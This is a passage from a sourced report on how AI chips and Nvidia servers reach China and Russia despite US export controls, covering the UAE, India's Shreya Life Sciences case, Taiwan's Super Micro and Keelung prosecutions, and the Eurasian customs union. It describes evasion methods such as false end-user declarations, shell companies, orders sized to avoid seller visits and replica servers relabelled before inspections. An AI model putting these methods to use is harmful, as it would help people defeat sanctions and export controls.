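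The Treasury's statement that goods were reaching Russia from the UAE is a US government finding made without a trial, much like an Entity List entry. It is good evidence that the trade existed in late 2023. The Emirati undertaking shows that the UAE government had accepted there was trade to restrict, but as reported it was only a promise, so it is weak evidence of how much of the trade stopped.

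These goods were mostly not AI chips. By February 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority List* (2024) had grown to 50 items, identified by six-digit customs codes. These codes are so broad that the one for processors and controllers covers both a cheap washing machine chip and a data center chip. Russia's weapons makers mainly need the cheap kind. Fortune (2026) also distinguishes the commodity chips found in Russian cruise missiles from the advanced AI chips smuggled to China. A trader can ship a thousand microcontrollers from Dubai to Moscow in a few boxes and needs no data center, so the business has little in common with selling servers that cost a quarter of a million dollars each.

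### AI chips through Dubai

For AI chips, the public case against the UAE appears to rest on a single sentence. In January 2025, US officials were looking into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through other countries. The Star's *US probing whether DeepSeek got Nvidia AI chips through Singapore, other countries* (2025) reported that an unnamed person familiar with the matter had told Reuters that organized smuggling of AI chips to China had been tracked out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

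That sentence names no company, chip model, quantity or date, and no charges or published documents support it. It still has some value because Reuters presumably judged that the person was in a position to know, but outsiders can't check it. There seems to be no established case of AI chips going from the UAE to China or Russia, and no better-documented allegation of either.

None of the twelve schemes in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversion cases runs through the UAE, according to the details given there. The five US prosecutions in EconoTimes' December 2026 round-up, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, involve transit points in Southeast Asia instead.

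In the autumn of 2026, federal prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that he told manufacturers the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send them on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and soon afterward an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. No court has ruled on these allegations.

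At the time, sending such servers to Malaysia or Singapore needed no US license, whereas sending them to Dubai has needed one since October 2023. That makes Dubai a bad choice for the first sale. It is little better as a second stop, because servers already in Malaysia can go directly to China, and a detour would add freight costs, more customs paperwork and another violation of US law.

The license requirement is only part of the explanation, because for most of the year after October 2022 a buyer in Dubai could order H100s about as freely as one in Singapore. But smuggling was probably small then, as a late-2023 Center for a New American Security analysis cited by Epoch AI concluded.

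The other possible explanation is that researchers have looked in the wrong place. For example, the Southeast Asian trade data behind C4ADS's count would not show a route from Taiwan to Dubai to Shenzhen. A similar search of Emirati customs records might find something. This problem affects prosecutions less, because investigators who start with an American seller follow its invoices to any country and should find a buyer in Dubai as easily as one in Kuala Lumpur. The license requirement therefore probably explains more of the gap than the choice of data does. If so, the risk of diversion could grow as more chips enter the UAE lawfully, because smugglers there would have more chips to divert.

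### The UAE's own export control law

The UAE's current export control law is *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation* (2021), which replaced a 2007 law, according to the law firm ATB Legal. The EOCN administers it, but separate authorities license nuclear and military goods. ATB Legal dates the EOCN to 2009, while the Cabinet's own regulations cite a founding resolution of 2021, perhaps because an earlier body previously did its work.

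On paper, the law applies throughout the country, including the free zones, and covers imports, exports, re-exports, brokering and the transfer of containers between ships. A trader needs a permit for any listed item and can't pass the goods to anyone else without a new one. Violations and attempted violations carry at least a year in prison, a fine of AED 100,000 to 1 million (about $27,000 to $272,000), or both. The court also confiscates the goods and deports foreign offenders. The top fine for an individual is less than the price of one server in the Lui indictment, but prison and confiscation would be much heavier penalties.

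The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (97) of 2024* limits permits to 60 days and requires traders to keep records for five years. Inspectors can check a container's seal against the number on its shipping papers, open the container and test its contents. Applicants must describe the route if the goods will pass through several countries. They need an end-user certificate, which verifies the final recipient, only if the EOCN considers it necessary.

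The ten conditions for a permit do not include approval of the re-export by the country whose rules cover the item. The end user must have any permission that the receiving country requires, and neither party may be on the UAE's own prohibition lists. Re-exporting an H100 to a Chinese company could meet all ten conditions and still violate the EAR. The EOCN can ask for more documents, and in practice it may well ask about US licenses, but the regulation does not require it to.

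The law also has to cover the chip. It applies to goods listed by the Cabinet or under UN Security Council resolutions. Its stated purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but the list is broader than that. *Navigating Export Controls*, by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, gives facial recognition, lasers and satellite navigation as examples of dual-use goods under the law. The Cabinet issued a new list in *Cabinet Resolution No. (156) of 2025*. Officials need a specific reason to act on an unlisted item, such as evidence of a link to prohibited weapons or an end user on a sanctions list, so they may have no grounds to stop an unlisted chip bound for a commercial AI lab in Shenzhen.

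The UAE's consolidated control list became public for the first time in 2022, according to the accounting firm PwC (2022). Before then, a free-zone trader who wanted to comply would have had trouble looking up what needed a permit.

### Testing the American praise

When BIS moved the UAE to group A:5 in July 2026, it called the country "a regional leader" in implementing a strategic trade control system. BIS added in the Federal Register that it keeps an Export Control Officer in the UAE, whose office works with Emirati authorities to keep illicit buyers from exploiting the country's new status or its "highly connected multi-modal logistics network".

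The praise is fair as a description of the law, because the UAE has a licensing office, published rules, serious penalties and jurisdiction over its free zones. But "regional" is a modest standard, and BIS did not say which neighbours it had compared the UAE with.

BIS gave less support for the claim that the system works. Its explanation cited defense ties, Emirati investment in the United States and cooperation against Iran, but no seizures, prosecutions or inspections. Less than seven weeks earlier, the Financial Times had reported the Telesun shipment of Chinese equipment. A system that screened well for military buyers in Iran should have had a decent chance of catching it, though one shipment can't refute a claim about the whole system, and Emirati officials may have stopped others that never became public. The UAE's stance on US sanctions, as CSIS describes it, is a bigger problem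 because better enforcement of Emirati law would not fix it.

The resident officer is useful mainly for checking known buyers. Jebel Ali alone has more than 11,000 companies, so even a few officers could visit only a tiny share. They would have no reason to visit a free-zone company that has never appeared in a US license application.

BIS seems to have given the praise less weight than the wording suggests. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, points out that the UAE belongs to none of the four international export control regimes, through which supplier countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, missiles, nuclear items, and chemical and biological items. BIS trusts the governments of most A:5 countries to run their own controls, but in the UAE it vets each recipient by name. A Jebel Ali trader whom BIS had not vetted needed the same US license for an H100 after the rule took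 effect as before.

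## India: Nvidia servers shipped on to Russia

The public evidence on India is much stronger than that on Dubai, and most of it concerns Russia. In 2024, a drug company in Mumbai sold more than a thousand top-end AI servers to Russian traders under its own name. The sales needed a US license that BIS would almost certainly have refused, but they seem to have been legal in India, so the company had little reason to hide them.

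### Shreya Life Sciences

Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024), reprinted by The Edge Malaysia (2024), revealed the sales on 27 October 2024. It used records from the trade-data firms ImportGenius and NBD. Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers, worth $300 million, to Russia between April and August 2024. Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S., imported them.

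Shreya is an established drug company, not a shell. Sujit Kumar Singh founded it in Moscow in 1995 to distribute medicines, and it later acquired factories that make insulin, antibiotics and other generic drugs. Between January 2022 and August 2024, it sold $22 million worth of medicine to Russia. Its five months of server sales were worth nearly fourteen times as much.

The company had also borrowed $86 million between 2011 and 2013 from Promsvyazbank, a state-owned Moscow bank that Russia turned into the main lender to its defense industry in 2018. In 2022–23, Shreya still owed the bank roughly $78 million, about 85 percent of its 7.6 billion rupees in borrowings. These ties may explain how a drug company came to sell servers to Russia, but Bloomberg did not report that the bank arranged the sales or paid for the servers.

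The computer trade began small in September 2022, when Shreya shipped $755,333 worth of assorted hardware to Lanprint, a Russian trader. Shreya stopped dealing with Lanprint and a related company, Silkway, two months before the United States sanctioned both in September 2023. It then switched to Main Chain, a company less than a year old whose director had previously run a tourism agency and a tour operator, both since liquidated. Someone involved may have anticipated the sanctions, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

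Dell's Indian subsidiary ordered the servers from Malaysia, and the shipping documents list the Singapore branch of another Dell company as the supplier. According to The Edge Malaysia's reprint, 1,407 XE9680s arrived in India from Malaysia between March and August 2024, and the papers for at least 834 of the servers sent to Russia gave Malaysia as their origin. About 300 of the 1,407 may have stayed in India. However, the records don't match individual servers arriving in India with those sent to Russia, and they don't cover sales inside India. If Dell sold the servers to an Indian distributor that resold them to Shreya, neither sale would appear in customs data.

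### How many chips, and which ones

The average price in the records is $260,000 per server, or $289 million for 1,111 servers. (Dividing the rounded $300 million by 1,111 gives $270,000.) Each XE9680 holds eight AI chips, so the shipments contained about 8,900 chips. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in the same year, about 16 times as many.

At $260,000 for an eight-chip server, each chip cost $32,500, including its share of the rest of the server. Legitimate buyers were paying roughly $200,000 to $250,000 for one at the time, so if the declared values are right, the Russian buyers paid a modest premium. That would make sense if Shreya was trading openly and didn't need to pay for shell companies or false leases.

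The customs evidence that the chips were H100s is good but incomplete. The servers' customs code, 847150, does not identify the chips inside, and TechSpot's *Russia skirts sanctions, acquires Nvidia, AMD chips* notes that the XE9680 model comes with either Nvidia's H100 or AMD's MI300X. Specifications are available for 998 of the servers and list H100s, for a total of 7,984 chips. The other 113 servers could have had either kind. The uncertainty matters little legally, because the United States restricts both.

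In principle, a server could contain less than its papers claim, but $260,000 would be an absurd price for one without AI chips.

The bigger gap is at the Russian end, because the records stop at two trading companies, Main Chain and I.S., and do not show who used the servers. Running all 1,111 would take about 14 megawatts, assuming 13 kilowatts per server as in the Bangkok case. A computer wholesaler is unlikely to have that much power capacity, so the two companies presumably sold most of the servers on.

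### Sanctions on Shreya and its neighbour

Three days after Bloomberg's article, on 30 October 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned Shreya and Main Chain as part of a much larger package. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC, 2024) found that Shreya had sent Russia hundreds of shipments of US-trademarked technology since 2023, including advanced servers designed for AI. The finding that Shreya sent AI servers to Russia is therefore official, but it was made without a trial. The number of servers and the chip model come from Bloomberg's documents.

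OFAC valued the shipments at "tens of millions of dollars", far below Bloomberg's $300 million. It may have counted only the shipments it could prove, or its evidence may predate the surge of spring 2024. Bloomberg's total could also be too high, although its server count and average price are at least consistent with each other.

Another count looks even harder to reconcile. LB.ua's *Росія закупила продукції Nvidia на понад 100 млн євро в обхід санкцій* (2026), a Ukrainian report on work by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, cites customs data showing that Russian companies have bought just over €100 million of Nvidia products since February 2022. Shreya's servers alone would come to roughly €275 million. More than 300 firms supplied the products, mostly from China, and the report does not mention India as a source. The most likely explanation is that Yle counted goods with Nvidia as the declared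 manufacturer, whereas a customs form for an XE9680 would probably name Dell. If so, the Yle figure leaves out most complete servers and is a poor guide to how many AI chips Russia has.

The sanctions bar Americans from most dealings with Shreya and expose foreign banks that serve it to penalties. OFAC's *In light of the designation of Shreya Life Sciences Private Limited* explains that Americans may still trade with the company in medicines and medical devices under a general license. Shreya remained on OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* at the end of December 2025.

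Main Chain also bought technology from a second Indian company, Hayers Infotech, which has the same registered address in Mumbai as Shreya. According to Bloomberg, Shreya and Hayers together exported $434 million of high-tech goods to Russia after February 2022. Britain froze Hayers' assets in September 2025. The *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2025) from OFSI, the British Treasury's sanctions office, lists Hayers' address as Shreya House and includes an email address on Shreya's domain. The notice contains only a general allegation that Hayers supplied funds, goods or technology that could help destabilize Ukraine, and does not mention servers.

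*UK Sanctions Regime Expansion* (2025), by the Indian law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, overstates Hayers' exports by attributing the whole $434 million to the company. If $300 million of that was Shreya's servers, Hayers exported at most about $134 million, and there is no public evidence of how much of that was AI hardware.

### What the companies said

Dell told Bloomberg it stopped selling in Russia in February 2022. It said it requires distributors to follow export rules and takes action against those that don't, up to ending the relationship. Nvidia and AMD said they work with partners to make sure sales comply with export controls. None of the companies explained in these replies how more than a thousand servers got from Dell's Indian subsidiary to a drug company.

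Shreya did not respond to Bloomberg's repeated requests for comment, and reporters who visited its office twice found nobody available to talk. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions* (2024) also records no response from the company.

### A license for Russia but not for India

Because India is in group A:5, the servers needed a US license only for the second leg of their journey, from India to Russia. The United States therefore had no chance to review the trade before that leg, and by then the seller had decided to ignore US law.

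If India had been in group D:4, like the UAE, someone would have had to apply to BIS before the servers left Malaysia. An application for 1,111 AI servers from a drug company that occupied three floors of an office building would have attracted attention. Shreya could have invented a more convincing end user, but would then have had to deceive BIS as well as the seller.

Even without a license requirement, a seller that knew of the diversion would have broken US rules. It is unclear how much Dell or its distributors knew, because there are no public records of the sales inside India. A seller that knew Shreya was the buyer had an obvious reason to ask where the servers were going.

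The United States punished the companies but left India's position under its export controls mostly unchanged. The AI Diffusion Rule placed India in its middle tier, but BIS never enforced the rule. According to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026), the November 2026 rule imposed new license requirements on Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but not on India.

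### What Indian law controls

India requires exporters to get permission before shipping anything on its SCOMET list (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). The government published its first control list in 1995, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2025), and the list now covers dual-use, nuclear-related and military goods, including software. A 2005 law on weapons of mass destruction also covers re-transfer, transit and trans-shipment, according to Mondaq's *India's export import controls and sanctions regime*, so Indian officials can stop some goods that are only passing through the country.

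That power doesn't help if the goods are not controlled. In mid-2024, Delhi's position was that the items Washington had complained about were not on the SCOMET list, according to a summary by Drishti IAS, which coaches candidates for India's civil service exams. This source is weak and predates the Shreya investigation. It also doesn't settle whether the XE9680 is controlled, since India follows the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international regime for arms and dual-use goods, and those lists include some high-performance computers. The Indian government has said that exports like Shreya's were legal, but it hasn't publicly explained how it classified the servers.

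In September 2025, India added a new category to the list. It covers items related to quantum computing, cryogenic electronics, semiconductor manufacturing and additive manufacturing, according to *SCOMET Update 2025* (2025) by the Indian law firm ELP. The category brings India's controls on chipmaking tools closer to Western ones, but ELP does not mention finished AI chips or servers.

India's United Nations (Security Council) Act of 1947 lets the government carry out sanctions when the Security Council calls for them, according to Global Sanctions, a legal reference site. India's trade policy, for example, bans trade with Iran in items listed under a Security Council resolution, according to Khaitan & Co's *Sanctions 2026* (2025). The Security Council has imposed no sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, because Russia has a veto. US and EU sanctions have no force in Indian law, so an Indian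 customs officer had no grounds under sanctions law to stop a server on its way to Moscow.

Delhi also has little political reason to change this. India has long depended on Russia for weapons and has bought large amounts of its oil since 2022. David O'Sullivan, the EU's sanctions envoy, told reporters that re-exports of battlefield goods through India had grown since December 2023 because of the "huge volume of rupees" Russia had earned from oil, rather than because of Indian policy. Rupees are easiest to spend in India, so one of Russia's few good uses for them is to buy whatever Indian traders can obtain.

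### Other Indian intermediaries

The United States sanctioned 19 Indian companies and two Indian nationals on 30 October 2024, according to *OFAC Casts Wide Net with Sanctions Against Russia-Linked Indian Targets* (Dalling, Bhabha and colleagues, 2024). Rediff (2024) names the 15 companies on the Treasury's list, which include a bearings company and a machine-tool maker. Shreya is the only one publicly linked to AI servers.

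The other formal US findings about Indian companies' trade with Russia concern more ordinary goods and are not evidence about AI chips. Deccan Herald's *Indian firms targeted in US sanctions amid fresh crackdown on Russia* reports that the State Department accused Futrevo of helping to supply high-priority parts to the maker of Russia's Orlan drones. BW Businessworld's *How US Sanctions Against Russia Affect Indian Businesses* describes two earlier US actions, one against Si2 Microsystems in 2023 for supplying integrated circuits to Russia and one against Crynofist Aviation in 2024 for exporting American goods there by deception.

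There is much less public evidence of chips going through India to China. Even if all the shipments that C4ADS counted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia had gone through India, they would be worth less than a twentieth of what Bloomberg attributes to Shreya.

Russian buyers may no longer need to go through India. In October 2026, according to WireScreen, a Chinese reseller called Foshan Runli Technology advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which it said were in Malaysia and could go to Russia through Hong Kong. Shreya's route also started in Malaysia but went through India. WireScreen could not confirm that any restricted chips had been shipped.

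### India's objections

The Indian government's main objection is that its companies broke no Indian law. Foreign ministry spokesman Randhir Jaiswal made this point soon after the October 2024 sanctions, as The Tribune's *In touch with US, sanctioned firms not in violation of Indian laws* reported. He also said that India belongs to three of the four multilateral export control regimes, according to Northeast Herald's *Firms sanctioned by US comply with Indian laws*. The UAE belongs to none. The only measure he described was the ministry's work with other Indian agencies to make companies more aware of the rules.

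The shipments were probably legal under Indian law, but the US complaint is about the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to the server wherever it goes. American officials did not treat Indian legality as a defense. When the sanctioned companies later met US officials and gave their side, one official told them to go through the formal US delisting process, according to LexBlog's *US-India discussion on Sanctions*.

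Before the sanctions, people familiar with the Indian government's view told Bloomberg that Delhi had looked into the companies Washington had flagged, that Shreya was not among them, and that Delhi considered the matter closed. If this is accurate, Washington sanctioned Shreya without first raising it with Delhi in that exchange, which helps explain the irritation. A US official said the Americans had been "very direct and blunt" with India about their concerns more generally.

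Indian lawyers have a better argument about evidence. The Legal 500's *EU's Largest Russia Sanctions Listings* (2026) counts 14 EU listings of companies and people based in India between February 2024 and October 2026. It says the EU appears to rely partly on commercial trade data that no authority has verified, so a company could be listed because of records it never had a chance to correct. Bloomberg's case against Shreya uses the same kind of data but has much more support, including Dell shipping documents and OFAC's finding.

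Another, broader complaint concerns cost. Bhandari's *Export Controls* says that India joined most of the multilateral regimes, then faced a growing number of unilateral US measures. In the Shreya case, following the US rules would have cost an Indian exporter about $300 million in sales that its own government considered lawful.

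## Taiwan: servers diverted from the country that assembles them

Smugglers in Taiwan often don't have to import servers before diverting them, because the chips and many of the servers are already on the island. Shreya, by contrast, had to bring its servers in from Malaysia before it could send them to Russia. In the two main Taiwanese cases, prosecutors have charged people who worked for Super Micro and Nvidia, and one of them, a Super Micro contractor, has pleaded guilty.

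### Buying at the source

Server makers including Super Micro have facilities in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Taiwan is a trusted destination under US rules, so most local buyers need no license, and the AI Diffusion Rule put it in the top tier. Companies in Taiwan also supply customers across Asia, so an order from Bangkok or Jakarta does not stand out.

This makes diversion harder to spot from trade figures. Comparing server imports with known data centers reveals little about Taiwan because it exports far more AI servers than it uses, and a few hundred diverted machines would be too small a share of that trade to notice.

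Assembly in Taiwan also changes who can divert the servers. The broker in Malaysia who rented data center space for a few weeks had to deceive the seller from outside the company, whereas the accused in Taiwan include managers who could allegedly release an order or influence an inspection.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert Super Micro's servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Each faced one count of conspiring to violate export control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and two other conspiracy counts,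 which carry up to five years each.

According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed executives at Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer that ordered more servers than it could house, to place orders as if the servers were for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, which then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so some may have crossed the Pacific twice before reaching a Chinese buyer.

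The Taiwanese leg would have looked like a company moving stock between its own sites. If the declared facts had been true, neither that leg nor the delivery to Company-1 would have needed a license. The alleged crime depends on the defendants knowing they were false.

Chang's alleged role was mostly inside the company. According to Nonproarchive, prosecutors claim that he and Liaw worked to lift holds that Super Micro's compliance team had put on shipments, and that he and Company-1's executives worked together to manage access during audits. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million in servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, so the brief hold that April evidently did not slow the trade for long.

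The best figure for the value of what prosecutors say was smuggled is $510 million. The better-known $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. An FBI official in the Justice Department's announcement spoke of "hundreds of servers", which is probably too low, since $510 million would buy about 2,000 at $250,000 each.

To hide the missing machines, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors saw some of the replicas in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto replicas, then repacked them in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men doing this. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can miss a replica with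 a convincing serial number, but would detect it by switching it on.

### Where the three defendants stand

Sun pleaded guilty in a Manhattan federal court on 8 October 2026, under a deal with prosecutors. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts. Three match the March charges, and the fourth, which concerns obstruction of justice, is new. The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

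Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Super Micro's board. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Patel writes for a small business site, so the new date is less certain than the pleas. As of October, Chang had not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The Justice Department described him as a fugitive in March.

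Sun's plea establishes the central allegation, that there was a conspiracy to send restricted servers to China and that he was part of it. It does not establish Liaw's or Chang's guilt, and the dollar figures are still the prosecutors' own. A defendant with a plea deal may also testify against the others, although there is no public report that Sun has agreed to.

Super Micro is not a defendant and says its employees deceived it. After an independent review, it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who was a senior vice president until the charges.

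### The 74 servers

Taiwan's main case began in Keelung. The coast guard uncovered the suspected smuggling of Super Micro servers on 20 May 2026, according to 台灣大紀元's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口 立院法制局：管制時點應提前* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked a court to detain three suspects, whom they accused of using false declarations to resell the servers to China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to 曾's Central News Agency article *台人涉違法銷售輝達晶片伺服器 經部籲業者勿違規* (2026).

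On 24 August, the Keelung prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight. The case covers 130 servers with B300 chips, the total in Stan (2026), *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*. AP gives the prosecutors' account of where they went:

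| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 |
| Directly to China | 16 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to China | 8 |
| Stopped and still in Taiwan | 56 |

The 74 servers that arrived would have held 592 chips if each was a standard eight-chip machine. Some defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan to receive servers, built fake websites and falsified information about the buyers. GZERO Media cites a New York Times report that the smugglers moved the machines with forklifts and shipping containers.

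The difficult part was getting past the sellers' checks. Prosecutors say company staff must visit any client that buys more than eight high-end servers. The Japanese batch was exactly eight, the largest order that would have avoided a visit, though that may be a coincidence. Local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have a reason to want the sale, often make these visits. GZERO Media notes that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with the smugglers.

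The prosecutors' "key figure" is an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang (not the Super Micro manager in the US case). They say he was responsible for authorizing the release of the chips, and are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for him and three others. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation with Taiwanese authorities had led to the arrest of its two former employees. Its account could be true even though the coast guard made the initial discovery.

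Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026) reported in June that Taiwan "doesn't consider unauthorized AI chip exports to China to be a crime", and that prosecutors have to charge smugglers under other local laws. In Keelung, the false paperwork appears to have given prosecutors grounds for charges, and a seller who declared everything truthfully might have broken only American law.

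### Other cases

Taiwanese legislators and journalists speak of repeated smuggling cases in 2026, but few of the other cases have public details. In an earlier case, TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and those chips reportedly ended up in a processor from Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker. The deception concerned whose chip TSMC was making, so the checks on server buyers would not have caught it.

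### What Taiwanese law covers

Taiwan controls exports through a list of "strategic high-tech commodities". Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act lets the Ministry of Economic Affairs decide which goods are on the list and which destinations are restricted areas. China is a restricted area, but only for 12 types of chipmaking equipment, according to the public broadcaster's report by 許 (2026), *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*. A Taiwanese company could therefore face prosecution for selling this equipment to China, but not for selling chips there.

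The ministry revised the list while the smuggling was under way. In November 2025, it proposed adding 18 items, covering advanced 3D printing, semiconductor equipment and quantum computers (Taipei Times, 2025). The changes took effect on 11 February 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei*. The additions did not include AI chips, and neither did India's update a few months earlier.

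A separate list of foreign buyers had more than 11,660 companies, organizations and people on it by November 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級？*. Taiwan treats any sale to a listed buyer as a possible military risk, whatever the goods, according to Law.asia's *A tougher regulatory framework is set to redefine how critical semiconductor technologies*. So an AI server bound for a listed Chinese company does come under Taiwan's controls. This does little to stop smugglers, who can set up a new company in Japan faster than officials can list it.

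The Foreign Trade Act's maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The fine is about a sixth of the price of one B300 server in the Keelung case.

### Changes since the cases

Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said in June 2026 that work on changing the law had begun. TechNews 科技新報's *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026) reported that the change needed agreement from the security, science and finance authorities. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align* (2026) reported that leaders in Taipei were also uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world.

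By October, Kung was more definite, telling Bloomberg that the ministry would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to the controlled list, which would make shipping them to China a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. He would not give a start date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of*.

American pressure is one reason for the change. In its 2026 trade agreement with the United States, Taiwan committed to keeping advanced chips and computing equipment from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to enforcing its controls with criminal penalties. It also agreed to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule, which keeps Taiwan-made chips under American jurisdiction (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). This could mean copying the American list of chips or claiming authority over servers after they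 leave Taiwan, though only the second would cover a resale in Indonesia.

Legislators from the ruling party have proposed going further. 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？* describes their bill, which would ban unlicensed exports to China of specified chips, along with key chipmaking materials, parts and equipment. Offenders would face up to ten years in prison, a possible fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million (roughly $155,000 to $310,000) and confiscation of the proceeds. Anyone who sent the goods through a third country would face the same penalties.

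At a legislative hearing on 2 November, Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued that much of the bill was unnecessary because Article 13 already allows the ministry to control chip exports to China by widening its official notice. According to 呂, in *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*, he also pointed out that Taiwan's list had no equivalent of 3A090, the US entry for AI chips, and that its restricted areas did not include Russia. Lin wants fines that rise with the value of the goods, since the current ones would hardly deter anyone in a $2.5 billion trade.

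If Lin is right about Article 13, Taiwan's delay was mainly a political choice, because the ministry could have controlled AI chips years ago without waiting for the legislature. The ministry might answer that a change affecting so large an industry needs broad agreement. Kung said roughly this in July, when he called for a full review and talks between ministries.

### Is enforcement working?

There is stronger evidence that enforcement works than there was at the start of 2026. Taiwan has stopped 56 servers, about 43 percent of those in the Keelung case, and charged people at two of the most important companies in the trade. In New York, Sun has admitted his part in a much larger scheme. The economy ministry says it coordinates closely with allied governments on cross-border cases.

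But most of this happened after the chips had gone. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, a year after the first US chip controls, and nobody faced charges until March 2026. The 43 percent is also a share of one detected case, so it doesn't show how many servers left Taiwan unnoticed.

Washington also acted late, because it relied on sellers to police their own sales to Taiwan and Thailand. Taiwan had no duty to criminalize violations of another country's rules, but its trade ministry says it repeatedly told exporters to follow American controls as well as local ones.

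The planned controls should be most effective against direct shipments, but only 16 of the 74 servers went straight to China. A customs officer in Keelung would have seen the other 58 as goods bound for Indonesia or Japan, and would have needed some reason to doubt the declared buyer to stop them.

The ministry acknowledges some of these limits, saying that high-end chips are small and valuable, that many smaller exporters have no internal compliance program, and that barred users can rent computing power remotely. Liu Meng-chun, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, called the proposed law declaratory and expects enforcement to fall short because the industry's supply chains span so many countries.

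Longer prison sentences could still be a stronger deterrent in Taiwan than elsewhere, because the alleged schemes depended on a few managers who had careers and homes at stake. A shell company's nominal director may be hard to find or have little to lose. Washington has meanwhile closed part of the gap by requiring a US license, since November 2026, to sell such servers to Indonesia, though not to an ordinary buyer in Japan.

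## Central Asia and the Caucasus

Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia belong to a customs union with Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, traders used the union to supply Russian buyers with electronics they could no longer get directly from the West. Nearly all the evidence of diversion through the region concerns ordinary chips, and there appears to be no public case involving AI chips or AI servers. Since 2025, however, the United States has licensed very large sales of AI chips to Armenia and Kazakhstan.

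### A border without customs checks

The customs union is part of the Eurasian Economic Union, whose members are Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. Goods clear customs when they enter the union and can then move between members about as freely as goods move inside the EU. Suppose a German company sells microchips to a company in Astana, the Kazakh capital. If the buyer resells them to Turkey, a Kazakh customs officer can ask for an export license or open the box, but there is no customs check at the border if it resells them to Moscow.

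At a press conference with the US secretary of state in February 2023, Kazakhstan's foreign minister gave this as the reason it was "very difficult" to stop sanctions evasion. *Kazakhstan Has Become a Pathway for the Supply of Russia's War Machine* (2023), an investigation by OCCRP, a network of reporters who cover organized crime and corruption, includes the remark. The country also has to monitor more than 7,000 kilometers of land border with Russia.

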